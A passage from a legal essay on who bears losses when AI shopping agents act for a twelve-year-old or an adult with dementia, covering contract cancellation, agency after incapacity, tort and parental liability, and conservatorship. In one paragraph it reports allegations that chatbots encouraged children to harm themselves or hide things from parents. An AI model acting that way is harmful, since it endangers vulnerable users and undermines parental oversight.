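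A practice is unfair under the FTC Act if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if its benefits do not outweigh the injury. Amazon argued that it gave refunds freely. According to the FTC's summary of the ruling, the judge replied that many customers probably never realized they had bought anything, and that those who did had to spend time seeking refunds. He did not think parents could reasonably have avoided the charges, because most did not know in-app purchases existed when Amazon introduced them, and the store labeled the apps as free. Amazon also claimed that customers preferred a seamless experience, but he saw no reason it could not offer one and still ask for consent.

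Amazon did not consistently require a password for purchases. Kelley Drye's *Federal Court Finds Amazon Liable for Kids’ In-App Purchases* says that from February 2013, Amazon asked for one if a purchase cost more than $20, if it was the second within five minutes, or if the parent had turned on parental controls. Entering the password once often authorized purchases for the next hour. Parents also used a password to link their Amazon account to a new device. Total Retail, a trade publication, quotes the judge as saying that a reasonable consumer who linked a device this way without knowing about in-app purchases "wouldn't assume she was authorizing unforeseen charges."

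The FTC wanted Amazon to pay a lump sum, but the judge ordered the company to notify customers and let them claim refunds, according to a later order in *Federal Trade Commission v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (US District Court for the Western District of Washington). Both sides appealed, then agreed to end the case in April 2017. The FTC (2017) announced that more than $70 million in charges might be eligible for refunds.

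Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite*, repeated several of Amazon's mistakes. The FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of Epic Games, Inc.* alleged that Epic saved customers' cards by default, which for more than a year let children buy the game's currency by pressing buttons, without a password. One parent complained that a ten-year-old could easily spend almost $500. In June 2018, Epic's own fraud consultant recommended asking for the card's security code, and Epic began doing so for most purchases that November. By then it had billed customers for more than $4 billion of game currency.

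Epic agreed to pay $245 million without admitting the allegations, except as needed to settle the case. By June 2025, refunds had reached nearly $200 million, according to the FTC (2025). They covered accidental purchases and locked accounts as well as children's spending.

The 2023 order against Epic also defines consent to a charge. To get permission for future charges, Epic must disclose their scope and duration, the account it will bill, and how to revoke the permission. It must also design the request to ensure that the person agreeing is the account holder. An AI agent that sent Maya an approval prompt for a charge to her parent's card would not meet this standard.

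The order binds only Epic, and parents cannot sue under the FTC Act themselves. The reasoning in the Amazon case is harder to apply to an AI agent, because a parent who connects a card to software advertised as able to shop can hardly claim not to know that it makes purchases. She can say that she never expected it to spend $1,400 on concert tickets at a child's request. Even then, the FTC might have to show whether the seller or the provider should have obtained her consent. Amazon and Epic billed customers themselves, but in Maya's purchase the seller took the money and the provider arranged the payment.

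### Maya's $1,400

If Maya is the buyer, she can cancel, and the seller has to return the $1,400 even if it had no way of discovering that she was twelve. She has to return the tickets if she still has them. If she has already been to the concert, Wisconsin's approach would probably still give her a full refund, while Tennessee's might let a seller who dealt fairly keep most or all of the price because she used what she bought.

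If a child's parent let her buy tickets with the card, the parent is probably the buyer and the deal stands. The result is slightly perverse, because a parent who openly allows a child to shop may have to pay, while one whose child secretly copied the card number has a good argument for getting the money back.

Many real families will fall somewhere between these two cases. Suppose the parent connected the card so that Maya could buy schoolbooks, and never mentioned a limit. The parent did not authorize concert tickets. The seller could argue apparent authority, but its only evidence was a working card. The Amazon ruling also supports the parent, since linking an account is not consent to every charge that follows. The parent should probably win, although the case would be weaker if earlier ticket purchases had appeared on the card statement and the parent had not objected.

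### Adults who lack capacity

George's dementia protects him less broadly than Maya's age protects her. Courts presume that adults have capacity, so George, or somebody acting for him, has to prove that he lacked it when he made the contract. A dementia diagnosis alone does not prove this, because people in the early stages can often still manage ordinary purchases.

Section 15 of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Second) of Contracts has two tests for whether mental illness or defect makes a contract voidable. A person meets the first if the illness or defect left them unable to understand the contract's nature and consequences in a reasonable manner. George might meet it if he did not realize he was paying for supplements, or thought each month's order was the only one. His claim could succeed even if the seller did not know about his condition.

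The second test covers a person who understands the transaction but cannot act reasonably in relation to it. Some forms of dementia weaken self-control before they affect understanding, so George might know what the supplements cost but be unable to stop ordering them. He can cancel on this ground only if the seller had reason to know of his condition.

Section 15 also protects some sellers who lose under these tests. If the terms were fair and the seller did not know about the illness, the buyer loses the right to cancel to the extent that canceling has become unjust, for example because the buyer has used the goods. A court can then divide the loss as it thinks fair.

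English law puts more weight on the other side's knowledge. In *Imperial Loan Co v Stone* (1892), a man of unsound mind had guaranteed a loan by signing a promissory note. The Court of Appeal held that he could avoid liability only if the lender had known of his condition. The rule now also applies if the other party ought to have known. A buyer who understood nothing about a purchase therefore still has to pay if the seller had no reason to suspect the lack of understanding.

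The UK Supreme Court's *Dunhill v Burgin* (2014) shows how harsh the ordinary contract rule could be. Joanne Dunhill suffered a severe head injury when a motorcycle hit her, and she settled her claim for £12,500. Her later lawyers valued it at more than £2 million, and the other side's lawyers at about £800,000. Nobody suggested that the motorcyclist knew or should have known that she lacked capacity, so the ordinary rule would have upheld the settlement. She escaped it because court rules require a judge to approve settlements for people who lack the capacity to conduct a lawsuit, a protection that doesn't apply to ordinary purchases such as an order for vitamins.

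Under sections 104 and 105 of Germany's Civil Code, by contrast, a contract is void if a lasting mental disorder prevents one party from exercising free will, whether or not the other party knew. An exception covers inexpensive everyday purchases once both sides have performed, but $1,400 a month would be difficult to fit into that exception.

### Authority given before the loss of capacity

George connected his AI agent to his bank account while he was well, and the seller may argue that his permission continued after he lost capacity. Two old English cases deal with the same question for human agents.

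In *Drew v. Nunn* (1879), a husband told a shopkeeper that his wife could buy goods on credit. He later became insane, and while he was in a mental home she ordered boots and shoes. After recovering, he refused to pay. The Court of Appeal held him liable, but Higgins, in *The Effect of Insanity on Agency Transactions*, shows that the three judges disagreed about why. One thought the husband's insanity had ended his wife's authority, but he still had to bear the loss because he had led the shopkeeper to trust her. Another thought it unnecessary to decide whether her authority had ended, since the shopkeeper had no notice of the insanity.

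In *Yonge v. Toynbee* (1910), a man hired solicitors to defend him in a defamation case and then became insane. The solicitors did not know this and continued with the case. When the other side found out, it asked the court to make the solicitors pay its wasted costs. The Court of Appeal held them liable despite their honest mistake, because the client's insanity had ended their authority and they had implicitly promised that they still had it.

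The cases are hard to reconcile if insanity ends an agent's authority immediately. Higgins, writing about half a century after *Yonge*, suggested separating an agent's authority from her power to bind the principal. If a collector tells an auctioneer that a friend will bid for him, then privately tells the friend not to, the friend loses her authority. But if she bids anyway, the collector has to pay because the auctioneer doesn't know about the change. On this approach, a principal who became insane would still be bound by ordinary purchases his agent made in his name before the seller learned of his insanity.

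Later English writing and decisions have not settled the matter. *Contracts Made by Agents on Behalf of Principals with Latent Mental Incapacity* (2015) argues that even a person who already lacks capacity can generally give an agent actual authority, provided the agent is reasonably unaware of the incapacity. In *Blankley v Central Manchester and Manchester Children's University Hospitals NHS Trust* (2015), the Court of Appeal held that a client's later incapacity did not end her agreement with her solicitors. But Hill (2026), in *Solicitor issuing claim without authority (Collatory Case)*, reports that an English court cited *Yonge* this year for the rule that solicitors who start a case guarantee their authority to do so.

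American law has moved toward protecting people who did not know that the principal had lost capacity. *Does the Agency Die When the Principal Becomes Mentally Incapacitated?* reports that the Restatement (Second) of Agency largely treated a principal's incapacity like his death, which could end an agent's authority without notice to anyone. Under § 3.08 of the Restatement (Third), the agent keeps her authority until she has notice that the loss of capacity is permanent or that a court has found the principal incapable. A third party can rely on her authority until it has the same notice. Under this rule, the solicitors in *Yonge* would probably not have had to pay.

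Notice includes what a person has reason to know. George's AI agent may have read an email from a memory clinic and put the appointment in his calendar. A human assistant who did this would have reason to ask whether George should still be spending $1,400 a month. Software cannot have notice in the legal sense, and it is unclear whether a provider has notice of something that its systems processed but no employee read. If courts decide that it does, providers will have a reason to look for signs of dementia; otherwise, George's authorization could continue indefinitely.

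### Could tapping "allow" create a durable power of attorney?

For human agents, a durable power of attorney solves the problem, because it is a written grant of authority that continues after the person who signed it loses capacity. Section 3.08 allows this if the grant is in a "written instrument," and state statutes supply the details. Under the Virginia Code, for example, incapacity ends a power of attorney only if the power is not durable.

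George, or more likely a seller, could argue that George's saved permissions amount to a power of attorney. The argument has some support in the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model statute that many states have adopted. Under the Act, a power is durable unless it says otherwise, the document can be electronic, and it need not use the words "power of attorney."

But the Act requires George to give authority to a person, which excludes the software. The provider is a legal person, but nothing on a typical permission screen appoints it to manage a user's affairs. Some states also require witnesses or a notary. A provider would also have reason to resist the appointment, because anyone who accepts a power of attorney has to act in good faith and usually loyally, and can be sued for failing to. I expect courts to treat "allow" as a software setting rather than a power of attorney.

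That is probably also the better result for George. A durable power is useful because he can choose a daughter or friend whose judgment he trusts and who will notice when his needs change. Meiklejohn quotes the agency scholar Warren Seavey's view that a principal may reduce, enlarge or end an agent's power at will. Once George can no longer do that, somebody else needs to watch the agent. Treating his old settings as durable would let the AI agent keep spending without making anyone responsible for watching it.

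### Who would pay, as the solicitors in *Yonge* did?

If George's authorization did end, a seller might look for someone who had promised that it continued. The rule behind *Yonge* came from *Collen v. Wright* (1857), under which a person who claims to contract for somebody else implicitly promises that he has authority, whether or not he knows that he lacks it. Reynolds, in *Breach of Warranty of Authority in Modern Times*, describes this as an unusual form of strict liability because it covers purely financial losses.

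The provider is the obvious candidate, since software cannot promise anything. Whether the provider has made such a promise depends on what the seller receives. If the AI agent only fills in George's name and card number, the provider has told the seller nothing. If the provider sends a credential stating that the AI agent is acting for George within certain limits, the case is much closer to *Yonge*. But the Law Gazette explains that an agent can avoid the implied promise by disclaiming it, and providers would presumably add a disclaimer to the credential as soon as a court held one of them liable.

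There is a fair argument against letting them do so. The solicitors in *Yonge* could at least have visited their client. But a provider has George's instructions and purchase history, while the supplement company has only his orders. Strict liability would still be expensive for a provider that had watched carefully and found nothing unusual, and the provider would pass some of that cost on to users who never lose capacity.

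### What a seller can find out

A seller can ask for proof of age, but an AI agent cannot easily supply it. A credential may show that Maya's account placed the order without showing who was using the account. FBT Gibbons makes the broader point that proof of which account or device acted does not prove that its owner intended the purchase. Such proof also does not show that the agent followed instructions. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, describes a study in which AI agents shopping for phones substantially exceeded the user's maximum budget about 10 percent of the time, and nearly 20 percent of the time when the budget was mid-range.

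Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) warned that merchants had no accepted way to prove that a cardholder had authorized a payment started by an AI agent, and that many were likely to block such payments with their existing fraud controls. OpenAI's requirement of a face or fingerprint scan helps somewhat because it ties each approval to a person who can unlock the phone. But if Maya's fingerprint unlocks it, the scan confirms the wrong person.

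Providers can check age more easily than sellers because they deal with the user directly. They can ask for an identity document or estimate age from a photograph. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested age-estimation software in 2024, the most accurate program was off by about three years on average on a large set of visa photographs. Software that accurate can identify most twelve-year-olds as children, but it can't reliably tell a seventeen-year-old from a nineteen-year-old. Providers could then tell sellers that a user is an adult. If a provider wrongly said this about Maya, she could still cancel, because her right to do so does not depend on what the seller believed. The seller might then have a claim against the provider.

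No comparable check exists for adult capacity. A birth certificate shows a person's age, which changes predictably. But the UK Supreme Court explained in *Dunhill* that courts judge capacity in relation to a particular decision, and that a person may be able to manage some of her affairs but not others. George might be able to buy groceries but unable to judge a $1,400 subscription. A doctor's certificate from March would be weak evidence of his capacity to place an order in September, and a store that demanded one from every older customer would soon lose most of them.

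An AI agent also removes the clues that sellers used to have about a buyer's capacity. A pharmacist might notice that George had asked the same question three times, or had forgotten that he came in yesterday. The agent sends a correctly spelled order with the right address. The seller doesn't see the confused messages behind the order, though the agent's provider may.

### George's $9,800

In most American states, George's best argument is that each order was his own and that he could not understand it. If he proves this, he can cancel even though the supplement company didn't know about his dementia. How much he recovers depends on what he has left and whether the price was fair. If the last two months' supplements are unopened, he should be able to return them for $2,800. A company that charged a normal price might keep much of the other $7,000, because he has used those supplements. If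 it charged several times what other sellers did, it would lose the protection for fair dealing, and he might recover the full $9,800.

The company would reply that George authorized the AI agent while he was well, and that under § 3.08 and *Drew* his authorization continued because nobody had notice of his dementia. I find this less convincing because the husband in *Drew* had personally told the shopkeeper to trust his wife, while George told the supplement company nothing. His capacity under § 3.04 is also judged when the agent acts, and he had lost it before the first order. The company's case would be much stronger if George had started the same monthly subscription himself before he became ill.

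In England, whether George could get most of his money back depends on what the company should have noticed. The first order would look normal and probably stand. By the fourth month, the company's records might show that George was buying far more than one person could safely take. If a court decided that the company should have asked questions at that point, George could cancel the last four orders and seek the return of $5,600. If the quantities were unremarkable, he would probably recover nothing.

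A contract that George can cancel remains binding until he cancels it, and he may not realize that anything is wrong. If his daughter finds the bottles in his garage, she can ask the company for a refund, but she cannot cancel the contracts herself unless he gave her a power of attorney while he was well or a court appoints her as his guardian.

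## Who pays when such a user's agent injures someone else?

Maya can cancel her ticket order because she is twelve, but her age protects her less against the small seller whose website her AI agent overloaded. The seller's claim is in tort, so there is no contract to cancel, and children can be liable in tort. George has even less protection. Dementia may let him return his supplements, but in most American states it does not excuse an adult who carelessly injures someone.

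Winning a case against Maya might not get the seller much money, because few twelve-year-olds have $8,000. The seller would rather sue her parents. American law makes that difficult, while French law can make parents pay even if they did nothing wrong.

### How careful does a child have to be?

American courts decide whether a child was negligent by comparing the child with other children. In *Donovan v. Sutton* (2021), a nine-year-old lost control on a beginners' ski slope and hit and injured a woman who had stopped to take a photograph. The Utah Supreme Court asked how much care a child of the same age, intelligence and experience would ordinarily have taken. The girl had been skiing slowly and had shouted a warning, and the court held that she was not negligent.

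Very young children cannot be negligent. In *Nielsen v. Bell* (2016), a boy aged four years and nine months threw a rubber dolphin at his babysitter, who lost the sight in one eye. The Utah Supreme Court adopted the rule in § 10 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts that a child younger than five is incapable of negligence. Children that young have little ability to foresee harm or control their impulses, so the threat of a lawsuit is unlikely to deter them. About a dozen states draw the line at seven and presume that a child between seven and fourteen is incapable of negligence unless the evidence shows otherwise, which would give Maya an initial advantage in those states.

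She probably wasn't negligent in the other states either. She wanted tickets, and nothing suggests that she expected her AI agent to keep reloading one seller's website. A careful adult might not have expected it either. The case would be different if she had told the agent to refresh the page constantly and then ignored its report that the site was failing. Many twelve-year-olds would realize that this could cause trouble for somebody.

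### Is running an AI agent an adult activity?

The lower standard does not apply when a child does something dangerous that adults normally do. In the Minnesota Supreme Court's *Dellwo v. Pearson* (1961), a 12-year-old boy drove a motorboat behind a couple who were fishing. His propeller caught the woman's line and pulled it until her reel broke apart, and a piece went through her glasses and injured her eye. The court held that he had to be as careful as an adult. It reasoned that people who see children throwing a ball can expect some carelessness, but they cannot tell whether a child is driving an approaching boat, and usually could not protect themselves even if they knew.

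This reasoning fits AI agents quite well. The small seller sees a flood of requests to its website and does not know that a twelve-year-old is behind them. The age limit of 18 on OpenAI's dots and Meta's Muse also suggests that running a personal agent is an activity for adults.

But the court in *Dellwo* was worried about powerful vehicles and catastrophic accidents. It declined to decide whether the adult standard should cover every activity that requires adult qualifications. The Minnesota Court of Appeals (1994) later extended the standard to teenagers handling guns, but again refused the broader rule. Binchy, in *The Adult Activities Doctrine in Negligence Law*, thinks the doctrine works well for cars, motorcycles and powerboats. Software that looks for concert tickets is much less dangerous than any of these, and OpenAI lets teenagers use another of its agents. Courts will probably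 keep the child's standard for ordinary shopping, though the case for the adult standard would be stronger if the agent flew a drone.

Another problem for the seller is that it lost only sales, and many American courts reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. It could instead try trespass to chattels, a tort that covers intentional interference with someone else's movable property. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's Supreme Court held that this tort applies to computers only if the defendant damages a system or impairs its functioning. Maya's agent did impair the website, but she meant it to find tickets, not to overload the site, so the seller would struggle to prove the necessary intent.

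### Why dementia is not a defense

Under Section 11 of the Restatement (Third), courts should consider an adult's physical disability when they decide whether he was negligent, but ignore a mental disability. A blind man has to be as careful as a reasonable blind person, but a man with dementia has to be as careful as a reasonable person without it. The Massachusetts Superior Court applied the rule on mental disability to a delirious hospital patient in *Gioia v. Ratner* (2016).

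Judges admit that this has little to do with blame. In *Carol Creasy v. Lloyd Rusk* (2000), the Indiana Supreme Court listed the usual policy reasons. Of two innocent people, the one who caused the loss should bear it. Liability gives relatives who hope to inherit a reason to restrain a dangerous person, and it removes any reason for defendants to fake an illness. Courts also avoid having to distinguish mental disability from ordinary differences in intelligence and temperament. Finally, people who live in the community should pay for the damage they do there.

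Most of these reasons do not apply to children. A birth certificate proves that Maya is twelve, and age is harder to fake in court than confusion. Childhood is also temporary, and everyone benefits from the lower standard while it lasts.

The argument about relatives is stronger for AI agents than for the people judges originally had in mind. Restraining a person used to mean locking him up, and it is terrible to encourage relatives to do that to protect an inheritance. Disconnecting George's agent from his bank account would restrict his freedom much less. But the incentive works only if his relatives know about the agent, and they may not find out until it has sold something.

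Eggen (2024) argues in *Mental Disabilities and Duty in Negligence Law* that the policy reasons are out of date and that brain imaging can now help diagnose mental conditions more accurately. More accurate diagnosis weakens the worry that people will fake a condition, but it does less to answer the claim that an innocent victim should not bear the loss. A scan might confirm that George has dementia without showing whether he understood what his agent was doing on a particular afternoon.

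Two exceptions exist, but neither helps George much. The first covers injuries to paid caregivers, and George's brother was not employed to look after him. In *Creasy*, an Alzheimer's patient kicked a nursing assistant who was putting him to bed. In the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *Gould v. American Family Mutual Insurance Company* (1996), another patient knocked down the head nurse of his dementia unit. Both courts held that the patient was not liable, because the nursing home had employed these women to deal with that danger.

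The second exception covers sudden illness. In *Breunig v. American Family* (1970), Erma Veith had a delusion while driving and hit an oncoming vehicle. Wisconsin's Supreme Court held that a sudden mental disorder could excuse a driver who had no warning, just as a heart attack could. The defense failed because the jury could find that earlier delusions had warned her. A user who has a stroke on Monday might rely on this exception if her AI agent injures someone on Tuesday. George's illness is gradual, and an early diagnosis would give him a reason to ask someone to watch the agent.

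A victim could also argue that George was careless while he was still well, for example by letting the agent sell his belongings without approval and never arranging for anyone to check it. His later dementia would then not affect whether he was negligent.

### When American parents have to pay

American parents are not liable for a child's tort merely because they are the parents, but they can be liable for supervising the child badly. Section 316 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts requires parents to take reasonable care to stop their child from intentionally harming people or creating an unreasonable risk of bodily harm. The duty applies when they have reason to know that they can control the child, and know or should know that they need to. Maya neither harmed anyone intentionally nor created such a risk, so § 316 doesn't help the seller. In *Donovan*, the Utah Supreme Court observed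 that most cases applying § 316 involved much worse behavior than a skiing accident, such as a shooting or a teenager throwing fireworks at people.

The Georgia Court of Appeals went further in *Boston v. Athearn* (2014). A 13-year-old used a computer provided by his parents to set up a fake Facebook page in a classmate's name. He and a friend filled it with racist and sexual posts and false claims that she took illegal drugs. When the school told his parents, they stopped him from seeing his friends after school for a week. They did not look at the page or tell him to delete it, and it stayed online for another 11 months. The court held that a jury could find the parents negligent for what they failed to do after the school contacted them.

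*Forced to Cyber-Spy* (Sawyer and Rubin, 2014) overstates the ruling in concluding that parents were now liable for what their children post on Facebook. The court did not require the parents to look for misconduct they had no reason to suspect, and it left the question of negligence to a jury. The case would still worry a parent who hears that her child's AI agent has posted something false and who leaves the post online.

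A parent can also be liable for negligent entrustment, which means carelessly giving a dangerous thing to someone likely to misuse it. The Georgia cases distinguish a loaded gun, which is dangerous in itself, from a golf club, which is dangerous only if someone misuses it. The parents of a five-year-old could be liable for an injury he caused with a golf club because they knew he had already hurt someone with one. An AI agent is more like a golf club than a gun, so the seller would need to show that Maya's parent had some warning, such as a complaint from another website. Many courts also limit entrustment claims to physical harm.

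Many states have statutes that make parents pay for a child's deliberate wrongs, usually up to a limit. Under section 1714.1 of the California Civil Code, a parent with custody and control is liable alongside a child whose willful misconduct injures a person or property. For a physical injury, the parent owes only medical, dental and hospital costs. The legislature set the limit at $25,000 and tied it to California's price index. The California Rules of Court's *Appendix B* (2025) raised it to $56,400 for each tort from July 1, 2025. That would cover $8,000, but Maya did not overload the website on purpose. If she had sent her agent to knock a classmate's online store offline, the statute might well apply.

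The family-purpose doctrine comes closer to making a parent answer for an accident. In the states that recognize it, a person who provides a car for the family's use is liable when a relative drives it negligently. In *Felcyn v. Gamble* (1932), the Minnesota Supreme Court refused to extend the doctrine to a family motorboat. Chief Justice Wilson dissented, arguing that a boat owner, like a car owner, provides the vehicle for the family's pleasure, so the relative driving it is serving the owner's purposes.

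A parent who pays for an AI agent and shares it with the family is in a similar position. Wilson's argument is logical enough, but it leaves out insurance. Nearly every state requires car owners to carry liability insurance, so the doctrine usually gives the victim access to an insurer. No similar requirement exists for AI agents. The doctrine also applies only if the relative was negligent. If Maya was as careful as an ordinary twelve-year-old, it does not make her parent liable.

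### Parents in Germany and France

Under section 832 of the German Civil Code, parents and others with a legal duty to supervise someone must pay for damage that person unlawfully causes, unless they prove that they supervised properly or that the damage would have happened anyway. Maya could also be liable. Section 828 excuses children under seven, but an older child is responsible if she is mature enough to understand that she may have to answer for what she did.

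German courts do not expect parents to watch their children constantly. In *Morpheus* (2012), the Federal Court of Justice considered a 13-year-old who had installed file-sharing software without his parents' knowledge, according to Jones Day's *Parents Are (Not Always) Liable For Their Children's Conduct* (2012). The court held that parents of a normally developed child who follows their basic rules usually do enough if they explain that illegal file-sharing is wrong and forbid it. They need to inspect the child's computer or restrict internet access only if they have concrete signs of disobedience.

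The small seller would also have trouble showing that German tort law covers its loss. *Civil Liabilities for Human Rights Violations* (2022) explains that this law protects only certain interests against negligence. Lost sales alone are usually not among them. German courts do protect an operating business from interference aimed at it, but Maya's agent was only looking for tickets.

French parents have much less room to defend themselves. Article 1242 of France's Civil Code makes parents who exercise parental authority liable for damage caused by their minor children. In the *Bertrand* case of 1997, a 12-year-old on a bicycle collided with a motorcycle. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, held that his father could escape liability only by proving force majeure (an unforeseeable and unavoidable outside event) or fault by the victim, so proof of good supervision was no defense.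 The court later held that parents are liable even if the child was not at fault, so long as the child's act directly caused the damage. In 2024, it held that separated parents who share parental authority are both liable, even if the child lives with only one of them. A father who had never seen Maya's AI agent could therefore have to pay for what it did.

French law makes the family bear the loss partly because families can insure against it, and home insurance there commonly covers damage caused by children. The rule is harsh on a careful parent without insurance, but it spares the seller from having to find out what Maya's parents knew about her software, which a stranger can rarely discover.

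### What should a parent know about a child's AI agent?

None of these rules requires a parent to understand how an AI model works. A reasonable parent should probably find out whether the agent can spend money or post publicly, keep the approval prompts on, and check its activity occasionally. She should do more if something goes wrong.

If Maya's parent gave her an account despite the provider's age limit, the seller would cite this as evidence of the parent's carelessness, though it is fairly weak evidence. In *Donovan*, the Utah Supreme Court explained that even a law sets the standard of care only if it was meant to protect people like the victim from that kind of harm. An age limit in a company's terms is not a law, and it is more likely meant to protect children and the company than other people's websites.

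Monitoring tools can strengthen or weaken a parent's defense. The Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction, *CACI No. 428. Parental Liability (Nonstatutory)* (2025), requires the victim to prove that the parent saw the dangerous behavior or knew of the child's dangerous habits, could have controlled the child, and failed to take reasonable care. A tool with alerts and a stop button gives the parent both knowledge and control. Suppose an app tells Maya's parent that the agent has loaded the same page 5,000 times. She has a good defense if she stops the agent, but if she dismisses the alert, she is in much the same position as Dustin's parents after the school contacted them.

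A parent who never installed the app may therefore be safer in court than one who installed it and missed an alert. That is a bad incentive, but courts can reduce it because § 316 also covers what a parent should have known. If nearly every family used such tools, a jury might decide that a careful parent would have used them too. In most American cases, courts still look for some earlier sign of trouble, as the German court did in *Morpheus*.

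### Custodial accounts

The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, published a proposal to give parents more of this knowledge and control. In *Child Safety Through Parental Authority*, Burtell and Thayer (2026) want Congress and the states to require AI companies to link a minor's account to a parent's by default. The parent could choose between weekly summaries and immediate alerts, and use plain English to set limits on content. App stores would verify users' ages and pass the information to AI companies, so a child could not avoid the link by opening an account alone.

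The proposal responds to chatbots that allegedly encouraged children to harm themselves or hide things from their parents. According to the complaint in one case, OpenAI's systems flagged more than 300 messages from Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who later died by suicide, but no notification reached his parents. Alerts could plainly help in such a case.

They would do less about Maya's agent. Burtell and Thayer propose alerting parents to words such as "suicide" and "murder," but not to unusual purchases or thousands of requests to a website. They also do not discuss who should pay an outsider whom the agent injures. To adapt their idea to AI agents, a legislature would need to add spending limits and extend the alerts to cover what the agent does as well as what the child types.

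Parental controls can also shift the burden of safety from companies to families. A company that designs a risky agent can say it warned the parents, who may be working a night shift or may not understand the warning. Burtell and Thayer's proposal partly answers this objection, since it would require companies to publish the risks they have found, their safeguards, and how well those safeguards work. But they say it "does not tell AI companies how to build their products," which leaves parents to deal with whatever the companies build.

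Tort law makes this shift more expensive for parents. Once Maya's parent receives an alert, the seller can argue that the parent knew about the danger and could have stopped it. A statute could require the alerts and provide that receiving one does not by itself make a parent liable to outsiders. Parents would then have less reason to turn the alerts off, and a provider that other law makes responsible could not use the alerts to pass that responsibility on to parents.

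### Maya's $8,000 and George's boat

This table shows the likely results, assuming that Maya did not expect the overload and that George's brother had left the boat with him.

| | United States | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Maya: $8,000 in lost sales** | The seller probably bears the loss | The seller probably bears the loss | Maya's parents probably pay |
| **George: boat sold for $6,000** | The brother can take back the boat; George owes the buyer a refund | The brother can take back the boat; the buyer can recover what George still has | The buyer probably keeps the boat; George owes his brother its value |

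Of the three countries, only France gives the small seller a good claim. French law compensates purely financial losses more readily than American or German law, and the seller does not have to prove that anyone was careless. The parents' best argument would be that the AI agent, rather than Maya, caused the damage. A court would probably reject it if she had set the agent to work, much as it would reject an argument that the bicycle caused the collision in *Bertrand*.

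The boat involves a different tort, conversion, which a person commits by treating someone else's property as his own, for example by selling it. He has to intend the sale, but he doesn't have to know that the property isn't his. In the United States, if George told his AI agent to sell the boat because he had forgotten whose it was, he is liable for its value. In *Gould*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court repeated the old rule that mental illness is a defense only if the tort requires malice or evil intent, and conversion requires neither.

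George's case is better if the agent listed the boat without being asked, because then he did not intend a sale. Software has no intent of its own that a court could attribute to him. His brother could still claim that George was negligent, and the court would compare George with a careful adult without dementia.

In the United States, a seller generally cannot pass on ownership that he doesn't have, so the brother can reclaim the boat even from an honest buyer and may not need to sue George. The buyer would then ask George to return the $6,000. If George has kept the money, he can return it and be no worse off than before the sale. If he has spent it on supplements, he has to find the money elsewhere, and the buyer may go unpaid.

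German law normally lets an honest buyer keep goods that the owner voluntarily left with the seller. But this rule protects the buyer only against the seller's lack of ownership. If George could not exercise free will when he sold the boat, the transfer is void and the brother still owns it. The buyer can claim his money back, but George can generally refuse to repay what he no longer has.

If the brother could not recover the boat, he would have to seek damages from George. Section 827 of the German Civil Code (BGB) excuses a person whose mental disorder prevents him from exercising free will. However, section 829 can still require him to pay if fairness demands it, the victim cannot recover from a supervisor, and paying would leave him enough to live on. Courts apply this rule sparingly. George might have to pay if he were rich and his brother poor, but not if both lived on modest pensions.

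In France, a buyer who honestly believes the seller owns the goods can usually keep them, unless they were lost or stolen. Special rules may apply if the boat is registered. George would owe his brother the boat's value, because article 414-3 of the French Civil Code requires people to compensate for harm they cause while suffering from a mental disorder.

None of these results requires George's relatives to pay for the boat. His daughter has no general duty to control him, even if she knows that he has dementia. In *Gioia*, a nurse injured by a delirious patient sued his wife, claiming that she had refused to let the hospital medicate him. The Massachusetts Superior Court dismissed the claim for lack of evidence and did not decide whether the wife, who was legally responsible for his health-care decisions, owed the nurse a duty. A court-appointed guardian would have clearer duties, but George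 does not have one.

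## What does guardianship law offer as a model?

George's daughter has neither the duty nor the power to control his AI agent. Guardianship law can give her that power, along with duties to George and a judge who checks her work. It may also be a model for the provider, which can already watch what the agent does.

In American usage, a guardian usually decides about personal matters, such as housing and medical care, while a conservator manages property. George's problem is money, so he needs a conservator.

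### How a conservator gets power

The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for the states, approved the Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act in July 2017, according to the NCEA, a US center on elder abuse. Maine has enacted a version, and a Hawaii bill, *H.B. No. 1440* (2023), sets out the text.

George's daughter can start the process by filing a petition. So can anyone who would be harmed if his property were not managed properly, which probably includes the brother whose boat he sold. The petitioner must explain why nothing less drastic would work. George can have a lawyer, and the hearing normally cannot go ahead unless George is there. A doctor, psychologist or other qualified person evaluates him before the hearing unless the judge already has enough information.

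The judge can appoint a conservator only on clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. The evidence must show that George cannot manage his property because he has trouble understanding information or making decisions, even with help. It must also show that he needs a conservator to prevent harm or a serious loss of property, or to obtain money for his care, and that no less restrictive arrangement would be enough. The Uniform Act counts "appropriate technological assistance" as a less restrictive arrangement. George's AI agent could therefore be a reason to refuse the petition if it reliably pays his electricity bill, even though his daughter filed the petition because the agent ordered supplements.

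A conservator gets only the powers that George's needs justify. The order might cover his savings and online purchases but leave him a weekly allowance to spend as he likes.

The conservator usually has to provide a bond, a guarantee that pays if she breaches her duties and typically comes from an insurer. The bond normally equals the property she controls plus a year's income, minus anything she cannot sell or spend without a court order. If George had $80,000 in savings and an income of $30,000, the bond would be $110,000 before that deduction. Within 60 days she has to file an inventory of his property and a plan with a budget. After that she normally files accounts every year, and the court has to review them. She needs the court's permission to sell his home or make a substantial gift. The court can replace her if she does the job badly.

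All this takes time, so if George's savings are disappearing quickly, the court can appoint an emergency conservator for up to 60 days and extend the appointment once.

England's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* also presumes that an adult has capacity. Others must take all practicable steps to help him decide before they treat him as unable to, and an unwise decision does not by itself prove that he lacks capacity. Anything they do for him must be in his best interests, and they must consider whether something less restrictive would work just as well. The Court of Protection can make a decision itself or appoint a deputy, whose role is much like that of an American conservator, but it should prefer a single decision to an appointment where it can.

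The two systems give different weight to what George would have wanted. Under the Maine Legislature's *Duties of conservator*, a conservator first asks what he would decide if he were able. She turns to his best interest only if she cannot work that out, or if his likely decision would seriously harm him. An English deputy must consider George's past and present wishes as part of deciding what is best for him. If George always bought expensive coffee, his conservator in Maine should keep buying it while he can afford it. An English deputy probably should too, but has a little more room to decide otherwise.

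### When a guardian pays personally

Under the Uniform Act, holding the office does not by itself make a guardian or conservator liable to others for what the person in her care does. If George had had a conservator when his AI agent sold the boat, his brother could not have made her pay just because she was George's conservator. This rule is much more lenient than the French rule for parents.

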